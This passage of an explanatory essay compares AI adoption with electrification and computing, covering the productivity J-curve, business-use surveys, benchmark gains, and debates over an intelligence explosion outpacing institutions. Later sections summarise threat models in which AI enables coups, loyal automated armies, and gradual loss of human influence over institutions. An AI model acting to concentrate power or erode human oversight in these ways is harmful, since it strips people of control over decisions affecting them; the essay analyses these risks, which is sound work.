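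These results undermine the idea that factories had to wait decades after buying motors to benefit from them, but motors still spread slowly. In Damron's data, 5% of cotton mills used electricity in 1905 and 83% in 1926. Water-powered mills, whose owners had invested heavily in the old system, switched more slowly than steam-powered mills. Corporations switched more readily than partnerships and individual owners, probably because they could raise money more easily. Being near a hydroelectric plant also helped, but only within about 30 kilometres.

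If early adopters of AI gain little from it, better technology will not help until they reorganise. If they gain a lot but most firms cannot adopt it, cheaper access could speed up adoption considerably.

### Solow's remark about computers

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American businesses had been buying computers for years, yet productivity was growing more slowly than in the 1950s and 1960s. Economists proposed three explanations: the statistics missed the gains, people had exaggerated what computers could do, or the gains would take longer to arrive.

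David favoured the third. By one measure, computers supplied 0.56% of the services American businesses got from their equipment in 1979 and 13.8% in 1990. In the late 1980s they were therefore about as widespread as electric motors had been in factories around 1900, when motors had not yet raised productivity much either.

Productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, from about 1.5% a year to nearly 3%, which Pethokoukis thinks made David look prescient. But growth slowed again after about 2004, so the computer boom was shorter and weaker than the one that followed electrification. David had warned in 2000 against expecting computers to repeat the history of electrification. His argument that it was too soon to be disappointed did not imply that a boom was certain.

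The guide to his 1990 paper mentions a difference that could make computers slower to absorb than motors. Factory owners eventually have to replace worn-out buildings, but a company's records and procedures do not wear out in the same way, so a bank can keep adding programs to a process designed for paper.

### Forty-five years on average

Studies of other technologies have also found long delays between invention and use. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization paper, repeated the analysis with 31 technologies and 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years.

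Both studies found shorter delays for newer technologies. Indonesia was 131 years behind Britain in steam and motor ships, while Vietnam was 11 years behind the United States in computers. The 45-year average includes many long delays in poor and colonised countries a century or more ago, so it does not predict how long an American or German company will take to adopt AI.

AI's date of invention is also hard to choose. The first neural network that learned from examples dates from the 1950s, the design behind today's language models was published in 2017, and ChatGPT was released in 2022. If the count starts with that first neural network, the 45 years ended around 2003.

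A country can get a technology early and still use it little. The World Intellectual Property Organization's paper found that developing economies used technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones. With ChatGPT, the lag before first use almost disappeared in many countries, because anyone with a phone and an internet connection could try it soon after its release unless the company or a government blocked it. How intensively people use AI now matters more than when they first get it.

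### The productivity J-curve

Even a successful reorganisation can make productivity look worse at first. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) attributes this to investments that national statistics mostly leave out, such as training staff and redesigning work.

Suppose 100 workers make 100 machines a year. For two years, ten of them stop making machines to plan a new system and learn to use it, so the firm makes only 90 a year. Statisticians count all 100 workers but do not count the new system as output, so measured productivity falls by 10%. In the third year everyone returns to production and the firm makes 120 machines. Measured productivity rises by a third, although the new system is only 20% better than the old one. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

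Brynjolfsson and his co-authors used share prices to estimate the hidden investment. If investors value a firm at much more than its buildings and equipment, and the difference is correlated with spending on computers, part of it may be the value of training and better organisation. After this correction, American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in the official figures. The estimate depends on investors valuing firms correctly, and a high share price can also reflect a monopoly or too much optimism.

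McElheran and colleagues (2025) found the expected dip in productivity among American manufacturers that adopted earlier kinds of AI, such as systems for inspecting products. The dip was larger at older factories, which fits David's point about established ways of working.

A failed technology starts with the same dip in productivity as one that follows the J-curve. A firm that spends two years on a useless system also makes 90 machines instead of 100, so its managers cannot tell from the dip whether a rise will follow. Low productivity growth in the first years of AI is therefore weak evidence for either side.

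### AI as normal technology

The best-known recent version of David's argument comes from the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that people and institutions will determine how AI spreads, as they did with electricity and the internet, and that its largest effects will probably take decades. They call those earlier technologies normal too, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant.

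*AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan, divides progress into stages with different speeds and illustrates them with software. The first stage is a new method or ability, such as a large language model. Next comes a product built on it, such as an editor that helps people write code. Then early adopters change what they do, as when people with no training make simple apps for themselves. The last stage is adaptation, when society reorganises around the new possibilities. Narayanan's example is extreme personalisation, where people could stop buying standard programs because they can have one made for each task.

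A new model can speed up invention without doing much to speed up use. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that tests of models mostly measure methods, so they provide little evidence of whether a product is useful. A model that passes the bar exam can answer many questions about law correctly, but lawyers' daily work consists of other tasks.

Safety is one reason AI is adopted slowly. "AI as Normal Technology" gives the example of a program that many American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its maker reported good results, but independent researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases. One of the signs it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it could "predict" an illness that the doctor had already noticed. Hospitals have good reason to test such a program for a long time before they rely on it, even if it uses a more intelligent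 model.

They draw on the history of electrification to argue that the other main cause of delay is organisation. A firm has to decide who may use AI, what information it can access and who checks its output. Laws can add further delay, for the reasons Ogburn and his successors described.

### Can AI speed up its own absorption?

The most serious weakness in the comparison with electricity is that an AI agent can do part of the work of adapting an organization to AI, whereas an electric motor could not design the factory around it. An agent can connect old programs to new ones, convert records and write instructions for staff. If engineers who understood the new technology were scarce in 1910, AI can fill many of the equivalent roles today at low cost.

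AI can speed up technical work more than it can speed up decisions about how to use the results. Suppose a hospital needs six months to write software for a new records system and another six to get doctors, managers and regulators to agree on how to use it. If AI reduces the first part to a week, the project still takes more than six months. AI can also help with the second part by drafting proposals and answering questions, but the people involved may disagree because their interests differ, and more information may not resolve that.

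AI also spreads through equipment that people already own. Electric power needed cables, generators and motors, whereas ChatGPT reached about 800 million weekly users in less than three years on existing phones and computers. In a September 2025 follow-up, "A guide to understanding AI as normal technology", Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the number of users shows little about how much people use a technology or for what. For almost a year after OpenAI introduced models that reason step by step, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users used one on a given day.

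That example also shows how quickly a barrier can be removed. Users had to select the reasoning model from a menu, and most never did. In August 2025 OpenAI released a version that chose for them, so they did not have to learn anything new. Within days, by the company's figures, the share using a reasoning model rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to its standard paid plan. Some of what looks like slow human adjustment may therefore be poor product design, which companies can fix much faster than habits or laws change.

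Another reply is that average adoption may not matter, because an intelligence explosion would need only a few AI companies to use AI well in their own research. These companies have the skills, the data and a strong incentive to do so. If METR is right that AI has already sped up progress at Anthropic, slow adoption elsewhere, such as in hospitals that still use fax machines, does not prevent the next model from being developed. The first of the four stages could advance quickly while the last hardly moved.

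*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay, argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, it does not follow that AI resembles earlier technologies in other ways. This objection is fair, because AI might help design better AI, which electricity could not do for itself. The reply concedes, however, that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

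In May 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued, in "AGI is not a milestone", that no threshold of ability will lead to sudden effects. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) Later that year they wrote a joint article with several people who had worked on the AI 2027 scenario and who expect superhuman AI soon. The two groups agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds a much stronger form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if it were built and deployed in the near future. This agreement narrows the dispute a good deal, but they still disagree about whether such a system is close, which cannot be settled from the history of factories.

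### How much businesses use AI

The measured share of businesses that use AI depends heavily on the survey question. The US Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and the share that said yes rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to nearly 10% in the summer of 2025. After the Bureau broadened the question to cover use in any part of the business, the share was about 18% by the start of 2026. In the European Union, Eurostat found that 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Among large firms, the 2025 share was 55%.

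*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure. About 70% of the almost 6,000 executives surveyed in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia said their firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of about an hour and a half a week. This is close to what Solow saw in 1987, when computers were widely used but had little visible effect on productivity statistics.

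Studies of individual workers find modest time savings. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who survey Americans about generative AI, estimated that it was saving 1.6% of all working hours by August 2025. That is about 38 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over users and non-users. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations to official records. They found that AI users saved about 3% of their time, and they found no measurable change in pay or recorded hours.

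Larger gains are possible when a firm builds AI into a job. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support workers at a software company where an AI suggested replies during chats. The workers resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained most. The task was narrow and the AI had a record of past chats to learn from, conditions that many offices lack.

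AI companies also report that people use only part of what their models can do. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* compared the tasks that language models could in theory speed up with those for which people used Claude at work. In computing and mathematical occupations, models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, while people used Claude for 33%. The second figure leaves out other companies' models, so the true gap is smaller. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that its typical "power user" used about seven times as much advanced reasoning as its typical user. Both companies profit if customers decide to use AI more, although the surveys of workers point in the same direction.

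These figures all predate the models of autumn 2026. Firms have since had more time to learn, but they also have much more technology to absorb.

### From 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The agents receive the same instructions and files as the freelancers, and reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its earlier model Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

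Ability on this test grew more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. No survey of business use has shown anything like that increase, so the gap between what AI can do and what firms do with it has almost certainly widened.

However, use could catch up abruptly. Suppose a firm has 100 projects that each take a professional ten hours, and checking an AI's attempt at one takes two. Without AI, the work takes 1,000 hours. If the AI succeeds on 2.5% of projects, the firm spends 200 hours checking and 975 redoing the failures, 175 more than without AI. At a 21% success rate the total is 990 hours, a saving of only 10, and at 41.3% it is 787. The AI saves time only once its success rate passes 20%, the ratio of checking time to working time. If AI improved for years below that point, firms would be right not to use it, even though this would look like a failure to absorb the technology.

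The threshold differs by task. Programmers can often test code automatically, so AI became useful to them early. Checking an architect's drawings takes longer, and a mistake can be dangerous. This helps to explain why absorption has been fast in some uses and slow in others, and why an average across them would describe none of them well. People have taken up AI as a personal tool far faster than factories took up electric motors. Firms have been slower to reorganise around it, though the adoption figures are still rising quickly. Where errors can kill people, as in hospitals, the constraints that Narayanan and Kapoor describe still slow adoption considerably.

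### Ninety thousand songs a day

Music shows what can happen when production becomes almost free but people cannot absorb much more. In October 2026 the streaming service Deezer said it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks accounted for only 1–3% of streams. If each lasts three minutes, a person would need about 188 days of nonstop listening to hear one day's AI-generated tracks.

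Most of that small audience may not be real people. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, typically because someone had programmed computers to play the tracks for the royalties. If 85% were also fraudulent in 2026, real people playing AI-generated tracks would account for between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams on the service.

Deezer is partly responsible for how little its AI tracks are played, because it labels them and keeps them out of its recommendations, so this is not a pure case of unabsorbed abundance. Some listeners would probably play more of the tracks if the service suggested them. Others want music by people and choose to ignore the tracks, as the Hopi chose to stay on their mesas. Even before AI, human musicians had uploaded far more music than anyone could hear.

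A factory owner in 1910 could eventually build a new factory, and a firm in 2026 can reorganise its offices, but Deezer's listeners cannot add hours to the day. Better AI might produce songs they prefer to the ones they play now, but each would displace something else, and almost all of the next day's 90,000 songs would still go unheard.

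## Fast machine research inside slow institutions

Vinge contrasted a future of superhuman minds with one of technological riches that society never absorbs. Since 2024 several writers have described a future with both, in which machines do research far faster than people can while governments, courts and voters make decisions at about their old pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse, of the Oxford research organisation Forethought, give the most detailed version in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in about ten years, and that people would struggle to make a century's worth of decisions in that time.

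### How the century fits into a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure progress by productivity. They assume it normally grows by 1.25% a year while research effort grows by 4%, so a century of progress multiplies productivity by about 3.5. They use the research equation from the section on Good, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. This makes r about 0.3, so technology as a whole does not speed itself up. Progress accelerates only because AI keeps adding research effort.

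To make progress ten times faster immediately, research effort would have to rise 21.5-fold, because extra researchers duplicate one another's work. To sustain that pace, effort would then have to grow by 40% a year, ten times the usual rate, because ideas keep getting harder to find. After ten years, it would be about 620 times its original level. If effort grew steadily instead of jumping at the start, it would have to roughly double every year, reaching about 1,000 times its original level after ten years.

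AI research effort was already growing much faster than that in 2025. Companies used 4.5 times as much computing power each year to train their largest models, and better algorithms made that power about three times as effective, for a combined gain of more than tenfold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that a company could use a tenfold gain to run ten times as many equally able AI researchers. The computing power available for running models also grew 2.5-fold a year, so total AI research effort grew about 25-fold a year. The table gives MacAskill and Moorhouse's two scenarios for the decade after AI matches human researchers.

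| Yearly growth | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | none | 2x |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5x | 5x |
| Computing power for running models | 2x | 2.5x |
| AI research effort | 5x | 25x |
| AI research effort over ten years | 10 million x | 100 trillion x |

The calculation from the conservative column gives about 300 years of progress in ten years. The conservative total is ten million in that calculation but ten billion in one passage.

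### Which assumptions matter

The margin is so wide that the conclusion would hold even if several of these inputs were badly wrong. In a footnote, for example, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a case in which halving the cost of running a model takes four times as much training instead of twice as much. In the conservative scenario, AI research effort would then grow about 3.2-fold a year, or 100,000-fold in ten years, which is still a hundred times what their argument requires.

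The decade begins only when AI can do almost all the thinking in research, which they consider likely within twenty years and possible within a few. It had not begun by late 2026, because people still did the parts of research that machines did worse.

The estimate also depends heavily on how well thinking can replace experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for slow experiments by raising the required growth in effort from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. But in another footnote they describe a more pessimistic model, credited to Phil Trammell. In this model, AI researchers first do everything they can in parallel. After that, they mostly have to wait for one experiment to end before starting the next, so each tenfold increase in effort adds only the same fixed amount to the rate of progress.

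In that model, progress reaches about 13 times today's speed only at the end of the conservative decade. The decade therefore contains about 70 years of progress instead of 300, even if ideas do not get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is then no longer clear. Changing one assumption about experiments removes the margin of thousands, so that margin is much less reassuring than it looks. A legislature would still find it very hard to keep up with 70 years of progress in ten.

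### The twentieth century by 1935

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such a pace by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years from 1925 to 1935. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and astronauts land on the Moon in 1929. The Cuban missile crisis takes 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that they would have taken a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

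The missile crisis is a vivid but imperfect example. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if everything sped up tenfold, people would also think ten times faster and history would take the same course. If only technology sped up, the leaders could still have had 13 days to negotiate, but a decade's worth of new weapons would have arrived every year, so they would have faced more crises and understood each one less well.

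They also offer a comparison that fits better, in which technology developed exactly as it did but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Like von Neumann, they assume that human reaction times stay fixed while tools get faster.

Institutions also have fixed schedules. During the Covid pandemic, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest one reason was a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. An AI that read the trial data in a minute would not have shortened the notice period, although the government could have changed the rule.

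### Decisions that would come too fast

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most important decisions "grand challenges", some of which concern weapons. They estimate that one large aircraft hangar could hold a deadly, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth, so a country could build such a force quickly and in secret. Other challenges concern political power. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials, who might abandon them, but an automated army could be completely loyal.

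Some of the questions would be new to almost every lawmaker. If AI systems turned out to deserve political rights, a rule of one vote per copy would give the most power to whichever system copied itself fastest. Countries would also have to decide who may take resources from space, and do so before the first country to get there turned a temporary lead into a permanent one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems could be left to a superintelligent AI that does what people want, but they think others would arise before such an AI exists. For example, a small group could use AI of only intermediate ability to seize a country, and would then control whatever came later.

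Some agreements are also possible only before the outcome is known. While neither the United States nor China knows which will get superintelligence first, each might prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's power and resources to a one-in-five chance of having them all. Once one of them has superintelligence, it has little reason to share.

Several of these dangers come from failures of law and institutions rather than failures to use a technology. A dictator with a robot army, for example, has used the technology effectively, but nobody agreed on rules before someone had the power to ignore them.

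### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reached a similar figure by different reasoning. He imagined millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He expected this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" to make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century".

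Amodei did not expect everything to change within days. Cells grow at their own speed, and many experiments have to be done in sequence. Data can be missing, as in particle physics, where physicists already have more theories than they can test. Some systems are chaotic, so even a very intelligent machine could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can. Laws and habits limit what people will allow, and the laws of physics limit everything. Amodei thought AI would find ways around many of these obstacles over time, but he was very sceptical that a hundred years of progress could fit into one.

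His optimism about biology rests on a guess that many more talented researchers could make major discoveries at least ten times as often. He estimates that about one such discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells, drives more than half of all progress in the field. His best example is the CRISPR system. Biologists had known of it in bacteria since the 1980s but took about 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. The example shows that some discoveries are delayed because nobody has had the idea. Such cases are easy to recognise afterwards, but it is much harder to count the discoveries that were delayed by a slow experiment.

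Amodei expects clinical trials to delay treatments less than many people think. Researchers need large trials mainly because most new drugs work only slightly better than nothing, and regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid in nine months because they worked so well. His argument that people generally use a drug once it exists is too optimistic for some illnesses. Cheap drugs for high blood pressure have existed for decades, yet only about one in five adults with the condition has it under control. Amodei himself guessed that perhaps half of AI's health benefits would reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years.

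He usefully distinguishes private choices from collective ones. People often complain about a new technology but usually adopt it if each person can decide separately, as with mobile phones. The technologies that societies do hold back, such as nuclear power, tend to need a political decision. If this is right, faster research would change what people buy long before it changed which technologies parliaments allow.

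His second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), is much warier. He still expects a century of progress in a decade, but adds that the problems it brings may also come fast. He wonders whether our social and political systems are mature enough for the power AI will give them. Medicine might greatly lengthen lives and alter human intelligence within a few years, and people might come to depend on AI so heavily that it directs their daily lives.

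Amodei also thinks that slow adoption will only "buy us time". If a large firm is slow to use AI, a start-up can help it or take its customers. The argument is plausible for firms, which can go bankrupt and be replaced, but it does not work for courts or parliaments, because no start-up can replace them. His scenario could therefore widen the gap between an economy that adapts by replacing its slowest firms and a legal system that cannot adapt this way.

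### Altman's gentle version

Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that the takeoff had started and was much less strange than it seemed it should be. People who had been amazed that AI could write a good paragraph soon wondered when it could write a good novel. "Wonders become routine, and then table stakes," he wrote. He thought living through the change would probably feel "impressive but manageable", because an exponential curve looks vertical ahead and flat behind.

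He admitted that whole classes of jobs might disappear, but said the world would get rich so quickly that governments could consider policies they could never afford before. He expected a new social contract to emerge through many gradual changes, and pointed to the new jobs that people found after the industrial revolution.

People do get used to new technology quickly, and Toffler's failed forecasts support Altman on this. But this is only psychological absorption. Americans had been used to railways and factory machines for decades before injured workers could rely on compensation. Altman's example of the industrial revolution is also weak, because people had generations to change jobs. And if the 2030s are "wildly different" from any earlier time, as he expects, then earlier times are a poor guide to how well people will cope.

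A reply called *Thanks For the Memos* accuses Altman of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when, by default, it will not be. But Altman does set conditions. He wants companies to work out how to make AI pursue what people want, and then to spread access widely. Like Vinge, he puts the problem of society absorbing the technology in a parenthesis, writing that with abundant intelligence and energy "(and good governance)" we could in theory have anything else.

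### Institutions that adapt too well

In all these accounts, trouble comes from institutions that change too slowly, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns about institutions that adopt AI readily. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people, because a firm cannot run without workers and a state cannot collect much tax from a population that earns nothing.

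AI could remove the second reason without anyone planning it. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that lets AI decide. Strikes lose their power when machines can do the strikers' jobs. If a government gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies, it has less reason to care whether its citizens are educated, healthy or content. The companies can also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the process harder to reverse.

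This could happen while everyone gets richer. Suppose people now receive 60% of an economy's income as wages. AI then makes the economy ten times larger, and their share falls to 12%. Their income doubles, but their share of all spending falls to a fifth of what it was, so producers respond much less to what they want. If AI companies also bid for land and energy, people could find even necessities harder to afford. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this "absolute" loss of power from the "relative" loss that growth can hide.

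Oil-rich states offer a partial test of this argument. Many governments that live on oil revenue give their citizens little say, which fits it. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive, at least for decades, when a state depends less on its people's work. However, Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, schools and army, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which a state would not need its people for such work.

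In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that people in such scenarios slide towards disaster without resisting. He argues that the scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protest, regulation and political conflict. People also respond to what they expect. Depositors can ruin a sound bank because they believe it will fail, and fear of AI could likewise set off upheaval before the machines could cause it. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

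This is a good objection to any forecast of a smooth decline, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues had already asked why people would not notice and coordinate. They answer that the pressures in the economy, politics and culture reinforce one another, so people would have to resist in all three together. Timing probably decides whether resistance succeeds, because a strike can win workers a lot while firms still need them but very little afterward.

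The remedies for the two kinds of danger conflict. MacAskill and Moorhouse want civil servants to get the best AI tools sooner, so that governments can keep up. Kulveit and colleagues think a government that relies on AI is partway to not needing people. Officials could try to take advice from AI and still make the decisions themselves, but that becomes difficult if the advice arrives faster than they can check it, because approving recommendations without reading them leaves the decision to the AI.

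### If research is slow too

The physical world, like institutions, may slow research. An AI can design a thousand reactors in a day, but someone has to build one to see whether it works. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that with so much AI thinking available, researchers could plan every experiment far more carefully, reuse old data and replace some tests with simulations. Later, robots could do the experiments and build the factories. High-tech factories now take about one to three years to build, so even a largely automated industry might at first double in size only every few years.

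They also reply that progress is an average, so rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation could bring it up to a century's worth even if medicine stood still. But "a century of progress" would then be a poor description of what people experienced, because a hundred years of mathematics without new medicines would make very different demands on society from those of the twentieth century.

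If experiments are slow, institutions have more time to prepare for new drugs, reactors and weapons, but they get no extra time where the work can be done entirely on a computer, as with software attacks, financial trading or political persuasion. Regulators would therefore get the least warning in the fields that would speed up first.

### If AI speeds up institutions

AI might help institutions as much as it helps laboratories. Amodei suggests that it could make legal decisions more consistent and help people get the public services they are entitled to. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to check facts, forecast the effects of policies and find agreements that rival countries would accept. In one experiment they cite, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months.

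They doubt this will be enough, partly because governments are slow to adopt the tools. In 2025, British and American officials in sensitive jobs could not easily use the best publicly available models. Politicians also tend to choose advisers for loyalty, and might ignore unwelcome advice from a machine.

Most of these obstacles are rules or habits, and a frightened government can change some of them within days. Elections and fair hearings are harder to speed up, because people need time to listen to one another and to object. If an institution decided everything at machine speed, it would avoid delay, but people would lose influence over its decisions, which is the problem Kulveit and colleagues describe.

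### Choosing to delay

Slowing the research down would give institutions more time, but Amodei considers this "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the method for building powerful AI is simple, so if one company stops, others will build it nearly as fast, and if all democracies stop, authoritarian countries will continue. He proposes instead to deny those countries advanced chips for a few years, so that democracies can use part of their lead to work on safety.

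His proposal for export controls weakens his argument that a slowdown is "untenable". Export controls can work only if few suppliers make the best chips and others can track where the chips go. Those conditions would also make it easier to verify an agreement between rivals to slow down, which leaves more room for policy than he allows. Such an agreement would still be very difficult, because AI has great military value and each side would fear cheating. Nuclear power, his example of a technology that politics held back, is not a close precedent, since no country lost a war by giving up reactors.

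MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss milder delays, such as compulsory safety tests before a company releases a model. They also suggest that faster progress now could make the later explosion gentler. If companies find the easy improvements to algorithms today, AI systems doing research will have fewer left to find in a rush. But powerful AI would then arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare for it.

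### A race to repair software

All these arguments can apply to a single case. Suppose researchers use AI to find a serious security flaw in software that ten million websites run. They report it privately to the developers, who write and release a fix.

Attackers can now compare the old version of the software with the new one to find the flaw, and AI can speed up that work too. Meanwhile, every site owner has to install the repair. If 95% of them do so within a week, which would be remarkably fast, attackers still have 500,000 targets. In security, the slowest owners can matter more than the average, which supports the view that institutions will fall behind.

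The case also supports the more hopeful view. The technology that created the emergency also gave defenders a head start, because the people who found the flaw wanted to repair it. Owners who need more time can take their sites offline for a few days without waiting for a law or a committee, a small example of choosing to delay.

That head start disappears if attackers find the flaw first, or if someone leaks it before the repair is ready. Attackers and defenders can both use AI, so better AI does not by itself favour either.

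Even so, a software flaw is an unusually easy problem for institutions. Almost everyone agrees that it is bad, the developers can write a fix without legislative approval, and each owner can install the fix separately. Few of the decisions on MacAskill and Moorhouse's list have any of these advantages.
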